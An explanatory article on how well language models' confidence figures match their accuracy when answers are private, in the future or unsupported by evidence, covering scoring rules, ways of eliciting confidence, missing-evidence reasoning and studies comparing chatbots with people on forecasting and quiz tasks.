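# Language model confidence when the answer is private, still in the future or unsupported by evidence

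## What a confidence figure should mean when the answer is hidden

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong, so researchers have looked for a confidence figure to attach to each answer, which should show how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated when its confidence figures match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are correct. It is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its average accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

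Much of the research uses trivia and exam questions, whose answers appear in the training text. A confident wrong answer to one of these is a failure of recall or reasoning. Other questions have answers that a model cannot recall or work out, such as what a stranger's medical file contains, who will win next month's election, or which card is face down on a table. A model can still be well calibrated on these questions. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred mornings and it rains on thirty of those days, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though the forecaster never knew whether it would rain.

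### How an answer comes to be hidden

In the simplest case, someone knows the answer but the model doesn't. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes software that fills in application forms from documents a student uploads. When a form asks about felony convictions and the student has uploaded no legal papers, the software marks the question as unanswerable and returns it to the student, who knows the answer. In automated tests, it flagged 15–20% of form questions as unanswerable. A sealed bid and an opponent's hidden playing piece are similar because the fact is private, but someone who knows it could reveal it.

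Nobody knows who will win next month's election, so even the best-informed person can offer only a probability. An event that happened after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, is an intermediate case. Even if newspapers covered it fully, it is as hidden as a future event to a model working from memory. A model with a search engine can look up what happened, but it can't look up the election result.

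Sometimes the answer depends on evidence that the model could have had but lacks, such as the decisive test in a diagnosis or the paragraph in a contract that names the date. The model usually sees part of the evidence, so the interesting quantity is how much its confidence changes with the evidence. It helps to treat a question and the evidence shown with it as one unit, an evidence state. The right confidence for the same question can be 95% in one evidence state and 30% in another.

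Matters of judgement differ from the other cases because informed people may disagree about the same evidence. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, hold that a model's confidence should match the spread of expert opinion. If seven in ten dermatologists would call a skin lesion malignant, the model should have 70% confidence in "malignant". Common practice is to record the majority opinion as the truth and discard the dissent. They show the effect of this on an artificial set of points in three clusters, where the labels are undisputed in two clusters and opinion splits 70 to 30 in the middle one. They adjusted the model's output with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides a model's raw scores by a single number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. Against the majority labels, the average gap between confidence and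 accuracy fell from 3.25% to 1.11%. Against labels drawn from the real split, it rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the scaling had made the model more confident on points where three people in ten disagreed with the majority.

This target suits questions of interpretation better than tumour diagnosis. A biopsy can usually establish whether a lesion is malignant, and seven in ten dermatologists can be wrong about it, so the split among them is evidence about the answer. When the question is whether one sentence implies another, there may be no correct answer beyond the split in people's judgments. The skin-lesion experiments also used simulated annotators, while the image and language experiments used real people.

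*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they should not answer, sorts its questions differently, into six groups: answer unknown, false premise, stale, subjective, underspecified context and underspecified intent. "Stale" covers events after training, "subjective" covers matters of viewpoint, and "underspecified context" covers missing evidence. False premises and unclear intent are faults in the question, with no hidden fact to estimate, so the useful reply is a correction or a request to clarify, without a probability.

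### Chance and ignorance

An older distinction in statistics separates aleatory (or "aleatoric") uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili should give 50% to each answer in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary (it means head), but they can't know the result of the toss until the coin lands.

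Whether uncertainty counts as ignorance or chance depends on what information is available, so we can't simply assign private records to the first and elections to the second. Chance, or aleatory uncertainty, is usually defined as the "irreducible" part. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of data points that overlap when only one measurement of each point is known. In the overlap, the uncertainty looks like pure chance, but a second measurement separates the groups cleanly. Because the uncertainty was irreducible only for someone limited to the first measurement, Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" both depend on the chosen setting.

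Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) observe in *Position* that a chatbot can ask the user a question or run a search during a conversation, and might learn about events after its cutoff or information private to the user this way. Uncertainty about a user's felony record is as irreducible as uncertainty about a coin toss given only the conversation so far, but it becomes reducible if we count the questions the chatbot could still ask. The paper follows Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who argued that in engineering models, people mostly call an uncertainty reducible or irreducible according to whether they intend to reduce it.

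The formal definitions also disagree. Suppose a learner knows that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, which makes it maximal here. Others define it by how many hypotheses remain, which makes it nearly zero. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite measurements by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, across many methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they measured much the same thing. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) also finds the distinction incoherent as researchers use it, and proposes starting from a decision and asking how much new data would reduce the expected loss. This question seems more useful for hidden answers because one has to name the data. The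 expected reduction from asking the user can then be considered separately from the expected reduction from waiting until election day, without settling which uncertainty is "really" chance.

Still, the old distinction is useful because a single probability doesn't show how much it should change with new evidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of completely unknown bias. The right probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2 for both. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is still 1/2 for the fair coin, but it is 11/12 for the unknown coin if every bias was equally likely at the start.

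*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model's internal activations distinguish uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to many possible answers. In its example about a Swedish lake, a model that cannot complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks only knowledge, whereas many different words could properly follow "Vänern is". The researchers trained simple classifiers on a small model's activations to predict whether a much larger model would be confident about the next word. Given one case where the larger model was confident and one where it was not, the classifiers ranked the confident case higher more than 90% of the time. The small model's activations therefore contain some information about which of its uncertainties a model with more knowledge would resolve. But neither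 model can reliably answer a question about an unpublished record, so the method would group that question with coin tosses, even though someone with access to the record could answer it.

### Scoring the figure

No single outcome can show that a 70% figure was wrong, so every measure uses a collection of answers. Suppose two models give the same ten answers, six of which are right. If one model assigns 90% confidence to each answer and the other assigns 60%, the second is better calibrated, and the standard measures quantify the difference.

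Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The 90% model's answers all fall in one bin, which gives it an ECE of 0.30, while the 60% model has an ECE of zero.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If the stated confidence is 90% for all ten answers, each of the six right answers adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each of the four wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 3.30 and an average of 0.33. If it is 60% for all ten, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36, for an average of 0.24.

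A reader can't tell from either model's confidence figures which six answers are right. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Each model gives all its answers the same confidence, so every comparison is a tie and both models score 0.5, the level of chance. Two other models both give higher confidence to the same five answers. Four of those five are right, compared with two of the other five.

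| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 80% on the stronger five, 40% on the rest | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 95% on the stronger five, 85% on the rest | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The last model discriminates as well as the third but has a worse Brier score than the model that assigns 60% to every answer. It is still more useful than the flat 60% for sorting answers into "keep" and "check", because its ranking of answers is informative and its overall confidence level is easy to correct afterwards.

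The Brier score mixes the two qualities, and a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them again. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives it as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. If $n_k$ of the $N$ answers have confidence $c_k$, a fraction $a_k$ of those are right, and $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy, then

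$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - c_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2 \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a).$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The second rewards a model for separating answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The third depends only on overall accuracy, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all four models. The 90% model scores 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33, and the third model scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20.

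Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain the uncertainty term as the score of a "base rate judge" who always reports how often the outcome occurs. (They add up the squared errors over each possible outcome, so a yes/no question scores twice as much on their scale as on this one.) In a forecasting tournament, all the entrants face the same events, so the term is the same for everyone. When the outcome is "the model's answer was right", the term depends on how often that model is right. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says 95% scores 0.0475, against 0.24 for the 60% model above, although both have perfect calibration and neither has any discrimination. A better Brier score may therefore show only that a model answered more questions correctly.

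AUROC has a related weakness. Steyvers and Peters (2025) warn in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that it tends to move with accuracy, so an apparent gain in discrimination can come from an easier task. ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of answers at 82% and 88% confidence, and 88% of the first group and 82% of the second are correct. Confidence is off by six points in each group, and the less confident group is more accurate, yet the bin shows no gap between average confidence and accuracy. Kumar and others showed that binning tends to make ECE understate miscalibration for this kind of reason, so *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports the Brier score.

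The Brier score has another virtue, which matters when a model learns from its score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that she actually holds, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected Brier score is

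$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Drop the squares and the property goes. With the plain difference between forecast and outcome as the penalty, and $q$ = 0.6, an honest 60% costs 0.48 on average and a claim of 100% costs only 0.40, so the rule pays people to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, which charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper and much harsher on confident errors: its penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus the logarithmic one. Ordinary exam marking, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or a blank, asks for no probability at all and makes a guess always worth a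 try, which is why some researchers now propose penalties for wrong answers.

### Three ways to get the figure

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one, and the number it gives is called its stated confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a prompt that shows the model the question and its own full response and asks for a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain).

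Token-probability confidence is based on the probabilities a model computes, not on the text it writes. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. They can also use a method called P(True), in which they show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token for "true".

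To measure sample agreement, one asks a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculates the share of replies that give the most common answer. If seven of ten replies give that answer, the figure is 70%.

Even in an ideal model, the probability of a word can differ from the probability of the event it describes. Wagner and Abend (2025) illustrate this in *Express Your Doubts* with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that imitates human writing should produce "heads" as often as people write it in such sentences, which may have little to do with this coin. A model that tries to be right as often as possible should answer "heads" every time, with all its probability on that word. A model that reports on the world should write "70%". Each model is doing its own task correctly. But measuring the second model's confidence by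 its token probabilities or by agreement among its samples would give 100% for an event with a 30% chance of not happening. The same could happen with an election. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model write it down, unless they train a separate estimator.

Small models often state unreliable confidence figures. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-following models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Steyvers and Peters find in their review that token probabilities usually track accuracy from question to question more closely than stated confidence does, although extra training on confidence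 improves the stated figures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a stated figure is just a readout of the token probabilities or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The research that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* surveys favours the second explanation, because activity inside the model near the end of the answer accounts for variation in stated confidence that the token probabilities do not.

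A claim that token probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used to measure the token probabilities, because changing it can reverse the result. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets. It kept every answer and stated confidence figure fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the answer's token probability. After a bare question, token probability averaged 0.15 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.73 and was above accuracy in all 20. The same models could therefore appear underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt. Token probability also became better at discriminating between correct and incorrect answers, with its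 AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which method had the lower ECE, by a margin larger than sampling error.

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking of methods. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares the methods for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems. Sample agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But when answers were kept in order of confidence, starting with the most confident, stated confidence had the lowest average error rate, at 0.30 against 0.44 for sample agreement. With only 50 questions, the margins of error are wide and all these differences fall within them, so the results don't show which method is best.

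Sample agreement is probably harder to trust when the answer is hidden, because it measures how stable a reply is. A model without access to a private record may give the same typical-looking guess ten times out of ten.

### What missing evidence should do to confidence

Suppose somebody asks whether two firms have agreed a deal. An email confirming it exists with probability 0.4. Given the email, the deal is 90% likely (people do back out), and without one it is 20% likely. Before anyone looks, the probability of a deal is the average over both possibilities:

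$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48.$$

Now someone searches the whole mailbox and finds no such email. The probability drops to 0.20. The probability before the search is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result, so whenever finding evidence would raise a probability, not finding it must lower it. This is why absence of evidence can be evidence of absence.

How far the probability should fall depends on how good the search is. In a hundred such cases, 40 have an email, and a search that finds an existing email 80% of the time turns up 32 of them. It finds nothing in the other 68 cases, which include 8 with an email it missed and 60 with no email. On average, 7.2 of the 8 and 12 of the 60 are deals, so the probability after this weaker search is 19.2/68, or 0.28. A search that can't find anything leaves the probability at 0.48, where it was before the search.

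Missing evidence should therefore change confidence if somebody looked for it, but not if nobody did. A prompt can look the same in both cases, because the email is absent either way. An experimenter may remove the email from every file that has one to test how a model responds. The model's confidence should then be 0.20 if it treats the file as complete, and 0.48 if it has been told about the removal. If the prompt does not explain why the email is missing, both answers are defensible, and it is hard to call either miscalibrated from one case. Withholding evidence can also be informative when the person withholding it has something to lose. For example, a seller who has a surveyor's report and refuses to show it gives the buyer some information about the house.

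When evidence is removed for reasons unrelated to the outcome, confidence should return to the base rate, the frequency of the outcome among similar cases before any evidence about this one. In the example the base rate is 0.48, but it can be far from a half. Suppose a company's customers pay 95% of invoices on time. If a bank statement shows that a particular invoice was paid on time, confidence should be near 100%. Without the statement, it should return to 95%. A model that fell to 50% would be badly underconfident, and over many invoices its Brier score would be 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for a model that used the base rate. For a stranger's four-digit PIN, the base rate of any one guess is about 1 in 10,000, so 50% would be far too confident. A confidence of 50% is correct only when there are two possible outcomes and the remaining evidence favours neither. Some recent training methods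 reward a model for adjusting its confidence to the evidence it is shown.

Deciding which cases count as "similar cases" takes judgement. Siegert describes the reference forecast as the fallback one would issue if the real forecast were unavailable, and warns that the long-run average is often a poor choice. In his example of forecasting European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, the long-run record had an error score of 0.22, where lower is better. A fallback that also used the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18, and a full seasonal forecasting system scored 0.138. A model without the decisive test result usually still has the patient's age and symptoms, so it should fall back on the frequency among similar patients, which may be far from the frequency in the whole population.

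The figures for the deal are probabilities of an event, but in experiments, a model asked a yes/no question gives its confidence in whichever answer it chooses. When the probability of a deal is 0.48, the better answer is "no deal", with 52% confidence. After the thorough search finds no evidence of a deal, the answer is still "no deal", but confidence in it correctly rises to 80%.

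## People and chatbots guess football results, drawings and a university's unpublished records

People are often overconfident too, but most tests of language models don't include a human comparison group. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave the same five tasks to people and chatbots between late 2023 and March 2025. The psychologists typed the questions by hand into the ordinary chat pages, using the best free version of each chatbot available at the time. Two tasks were about events that hadn't happened yet. The other three had answers that somebody knew but a chatbot would struggle to look up.

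### Football games and Oscar winners

For ten weeks of the 2023–24 American football season, ChatGPT-3.5, Google Bard and about 50 new volunteers a week (502 in total) predicted the winner of every National Football League game. They all saw who was playing, where, and how each team had done so far. They gave each prediction a confidence between 50% and 100%, and after finishing each week's predictions, they estimated how many would come true.

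ChatGPT was right on 66.4% of games, and its expected accuracy was 67.1%. People were right on 60.6% and expected 58.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. Bard was right on 56.7%, and its expected accuracy was 65.7%, but with only ten weeks of data this gap falls just short of statistical significance.

Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in averages like these, so Cash and colleagues also measured how far each estimate was from that week's score, in either direction. The average miss was 9.4 percentage points for ChatGPT and 15.7 for people. ChatGPT's miss was about as small as possible, because a forecaster with a two-in-three chance of getting each of 15 games right would miss its weekly score by roughly ten points on average through luck alone, even if it knew those odds exactly. People missed by more mostly because their estimates of their own ability varied widely. The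 standard deviation was 17 points for people and 2 for ChatGPT, a single program that gives nearly the same estimate every week.

People and chatbots were only slightly better than chance at telling which of their predictions were correct. The AUROC was 0.52 for people, 0.55 for ChatGPT and 0.60 for Bard, where 0.5 is chance.

The Oscars task took place on 9 March 2024, the day before the ceremony, and covered nine categories with five nominees each. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Bard's successor) each did the task 15 times. On average, people got 3.65 categories right and predicted 4.29, ChatGPT got 5.20 and predicted 5.83, and Gemini got 6.13 and predicted 6.13. Gemini's exact match is weak evidence of perfect calibration because there were only nine categories. If all 15 runs had picked the same favourite in one category and it had lost, Gemini's average score would have dropped by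 a whole category while its prediction stayed the same. ChatGPT was clearly better at discrimination on this task, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.58 for both people and Gemini.

These two tasks provide no evidence that chatbots are worse than people at judging how likely they are to be right about future events, but the tasks are small and the models are very old. Later forecasting systems, which search for their own evidence, have a much larger track record.

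### Estimates before the task and after it

In the other three tasks, participants estimated their total score twice. They did a few practice questions with feedback, then predicted how many of the main questions they would get right. They then answered those questions without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. Someone who notices during a quiz that it is going badly should lower the second estimate.

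The first of these tasks was a version of Pictionary, in May and June 2024. Five amateur artists had 20 seconds per drawing, and participants guessed what 20 of the sketches showed. The trivia task, in January and February 2025, had 22 questions on details that would take real work to find online. For example, 522 baseball players hit at least one home run in the 2024 season; did more or fewer than 75 of them hit exactly one? (Fewer: it was 69.)

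The last task, in March 2025, came closest to having hidden answers. It had 30 questions about an unnamed "mid-sized private university in the Midwest". The researchers asked whether one sports team had a higher grade average than another, whether one group of courses had better student ratings than another, and whether the most expensive jacket in the campus bookstore cost more than $125. University officials supplied the grades and ratings, and a research assistant collected the bookstore prices in person. None of the data was online. In the Psychonomic Society podcast *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer compares this kind of question to asking how much money he has in the bank, which he knows but hopes not everybody does.

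| Task and participant | Average right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (20)** | | | |
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |
| **Trivia (22, guessing gives 11)** | | | |
| People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 |
| GPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 |
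| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 |
| **University (30, guessing gives 15)** | | | |
| People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 |
| GPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 |

Gemini's overconfidence on the sketches is the most extreme in the paper. It recognised fewer than one drawing in 20, but its estimate was ten beforehand and more than 14 afterwards. Its confidence still tended to be higher for the few guesses it got right. Its AUROC was 0.74, close to the 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT, though this figure is uncertain because it rests on so few correct answers.

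On the university questions, a participant who knew nothing should expect to get 15 right by guessing. GPT-4o expected almost 23, or about 76%, but got 16.30, little better than chance. Sonnet 3.7 predicted its score accurately, expecting 18.94 and getting 19.28. It had no more access to the university's files than GPT-4o did, but general knowledge about American colleges probably helps with some of these questions. Sonnet's confidence in individual answers still barely distinguished right ones from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. All the participants, including the people, had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.58.

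The statistics in the paper make these results look firmer than they are. Cash and colleagues ran each chatbot 100 times on the trivia and university questions and treated each run like a separate person. They acknowledge that the runs aren't independent, since a chatbot tends to repeat itself. Sonnet repeated itself enough that its scores had a standard deviation of only 1.16, when an independent 64% chance of getting each question right in every run would give about 2.6. The 100 runs therefore measure Sonnet's performance on these 30 questions well, but are weak evidence of how it would do on 30 others. Someone flipping a coin would get 19 or more out of 30 about one time in ten, so Sonnet's good score could partly reflect similar luck. GPT-4o's shortfall of more than six questions is harder to attribute to luck.

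### The headline and the results

Carnegie Mellon University announced the paper under the headline "AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident — Even When They're Wrong". In the announcement, Bittel writes that people and chatbots both tended to be overconfident, but that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. A later survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), summarises the paper similarly and describes the failure to adjust as a limitation not observed in humans.

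The headline fits ChatGPT and Gemini on the last three tasks, but not ChatGPT on football or Gemini on the Oscars. Sonnet mostly showed the opposite pattern, with three of its four estimates lower than the number of answers it got right. Cash and colleagues also compared each chatbot's average miss with people's on each task. The chatbots did better in 13 of 24 comparisons, worse in seven and about the same in four. On AUROC, they did better in ten of 28, worse in four and about the same in the rest. The researchers conclude that chatbots' confidence judgements are about as accurate as people's, perhaps slightly more so.

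People lowered their estimates after all three tasks, but this made the estimates more accurate on only two. On the sketches and the university questions, they had started too high, so lowering their estimates brought them closer to their scores. On the trivia, their first estimate was almost exactly right, and they lowered it to 9.69, which is below the score expected from random guessing. They presumably felt they had done badly, but they didn't account for the fact that guessing between two options earns about half the points on average.

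Most chatbots instead raised their estimates. Sonnet did so after both quizzes, which improved its calibration on the trivia, where it had started too low, and worsened it on the university questions, where it had started about right. The same upward drift explains both changes, so neither shows whether it learned from experience. A test of learning would check whether the people or runs that did worst also lowered their estimates most. The averages don't show that for anyone, though Gemini's claim of 14 sketches after getting one right is clear evidence that it didn't learn.

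### Does answering leave anything to learn from?

Cash and colleagues explain the before-and-after results with the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that people judge their own performance using three kinds of cue. The first comes from the task, such as how obscure a question is. The second comes from the circumstances, such as being told to take your time. The third comes from the experience of answering. A name that comes to mind at once seems more likely to be right than one that takes a minute of effort. Cash and Oppenheimer had argued in 2024 that chatbots can learn the first kind from their training text but can't have the third, because they have no experience of ease or effort. If so, taking a quiz gives a chatbot no new information about its performance, and therefore no reason to revise its estimate.

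Claude Haiku 3.5 appears to be a counterexample, because its second estimate was closer to its score than its first on both quizzes. The authors say this merits further study. Haiku probably just became more modest after starting too high both times, rather than drawing on something the other models lacked. If it had a usable signal of how well each answer had gone, its confidence should have been higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.48 on the trivia and 0.54 on the university questions, where 0.5 is chance.

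People fail this test too. They feel ease and effort, yet their AUROC on the trivia was 0.50, no better than chance. On the sketches, people could tell their good guesses from their bad ones, and ChatGPT-4 could do so nearly as well, but it then overestimated its total score by more than three. It may have relied only on cues in the drawings, since ChatGPT and people tended to be confident about the same items (a correlation of 0.88). So the experiments don't really isolate experience-based cues. They show that several chatbots from 2024 and 2025 estimated their total scores poorly, which could have many causes.

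More direct evidence comes from looking inside a model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traced stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to activity that appears just after the answer, before the model has read any request for a confidence rating. When the researchers copied this activity from a question answered with low confidence into one answered with high confidence, the stated confidence dropped, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect. Producing an answer therefore leaves a trace the model can use later, whether or not it feels anything. The experiment covered only single trivia answers. Models might still be bad at combining the traces from 20 answers into a total, even if the traces are good.

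If answering a question gives a model evidence about whether it is right, its confidence should usually be better after an answer than before it. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested this on two much newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem before attempting it, then solved it and gave a second estimate after seeing its own answer. The second estimate was better in most cases. For Claude on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.79. For GPT-5.4 on logic puzzles, ECE improved from 0.48 to 0.29, but for Claude on the same puzzles it worsened from 0.34 to 0.47. On trivia, neither model's ECE changed much. The gains may arise because a worked solution gives a model more to learn from than a one-word answer does. Reading a solution that is wrong but convincing can also make the estimate worse.

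Kale also tested the models on 201 questions that three native Marathi speakers wrote about local news from western India. The models had probably seen little of this news in training, so the questions come closer to having hidden answers. On these questions, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.52 before answering, compared with an ECE of 0.20 on ordinary English trivia. Translating the ordinary trivia into Marathi barely changed the model's calibration, so language wasn't the main difficulty. After answering, its ECE on the local questions fell to 0.29, which is still poor.

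In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models work through 499 software repairs and asked them after every step to estimate their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at the end than at the first step at distinguishing repairs that would succeed from those that would fail, although the intervening work should have given every model more information.

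*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence can also fall without good reason. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through a repair to 17% at three quarters, and it dropped about as much on repairs that worked as on those that failed. This resembles the people who lost confidence during the trivia quiz. Estimates made before a repair distinguished successful repairs from failed ones slightly better than a review of the finished code did, but the margins of error are wide. The reviewer was also a fresh copy of the model that hadn't written the code, so the comparison has little bearing on whether answering leaves a trace.

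None of these models received feedback on its performance. Barkan and colleagues also ran an experiment with feedback, in which a model could accept or decline nine small programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. They chose the contracts so that each model would fail half of them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predicted success rate as the failures accumulated. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its prediction somewhat, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time, which raised its profit. It became more cautious in general, much as Haiku seems to have done without feedback, but no better at predicting which contracts it could complete.

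### Confidence that moves less than difficulty

The same model can be overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another, and much of the difference comes from how hard the questions are. People tend to overestimate themselves on hard tests and underestimate themselves on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, reported this effect in three models from 2024. GPT-4o answered 95% of high-school biology questions correctly, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy was 3 points. On expert-level chemistry, it answered 35% correctly, and the gap was 49 points.

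They also tried something close to the "before" estimates of Cash and colleagues, showing a model ten questions and asking only how many it could answer. The gap on expert chemistry fell to 16 points, but this seems to work partly by lowering confidence everywhere. On college biology, where the open model Llama 3 70B was right 90% of the time, its gap grew from 1 point to 17, which is more than overconfidence alone can produce at that accuracy.

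Measuring difficulty by how many answers turn out right can produce a hard-easy effect by luck alone. Suppose a model always states 70% confidence and has a 70% chance of being right on every question. If it takes many ten-question quizzes and they are sorted by score, it will look 20 points overconfident on the quizzes where it got five right and 20 points underconfident on those where it got nine right. Avoiding this requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the answers.

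*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LifeEval. In a typical question, the model must guess the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and say how sure it is that the guess is within five years. The questions vary the margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years), the person's sex and the minimum age. A wider margin or a higher minimum age makes the question easier without changing its subject. A higher minimum age helps because a man who has already reached 80 has fewer years left to live, which narrows the range of likely answers.

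Nobody knows when a particular person will die, but the US Social Security Administration publishes the share of people who die at each age. For a guess of age $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, the chance of being right is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the probability that someone of that sex and minimum age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that a person who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. This makes LifeEval unusual among tests of confidence, because the life table gives the right figure for each question separately. The difficulty of a question is one minus the chance of being right with the best possible guess.

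With a one-year margin, the 11 models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, and the true chance was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. The models were more confident on the easier questions, but their confidence rose by only 46 points while the true chance rose by 82, or about 0.56 points for every point it should have risen.

Partial movement like this is enough to produce errors in both directions. A straight line through the two averages gives

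$$\text{confidence} = 28.8 + 0.56 \times \text{true chance},$$

with both in percentage points. At a true chance of 40%, confidence would be about 51%, which is 11 points too high. At 80% it would be about 74%, which is 6 points too low. The two agree at around 66%. Whether such a model looks overconfident or underconfident overall therefore depends on how many of the test questions are harder than that. Real models needn't follow a straight line between the two averages, but any model whose confidence is too high at one end and too low at the other must cross over somewhere.

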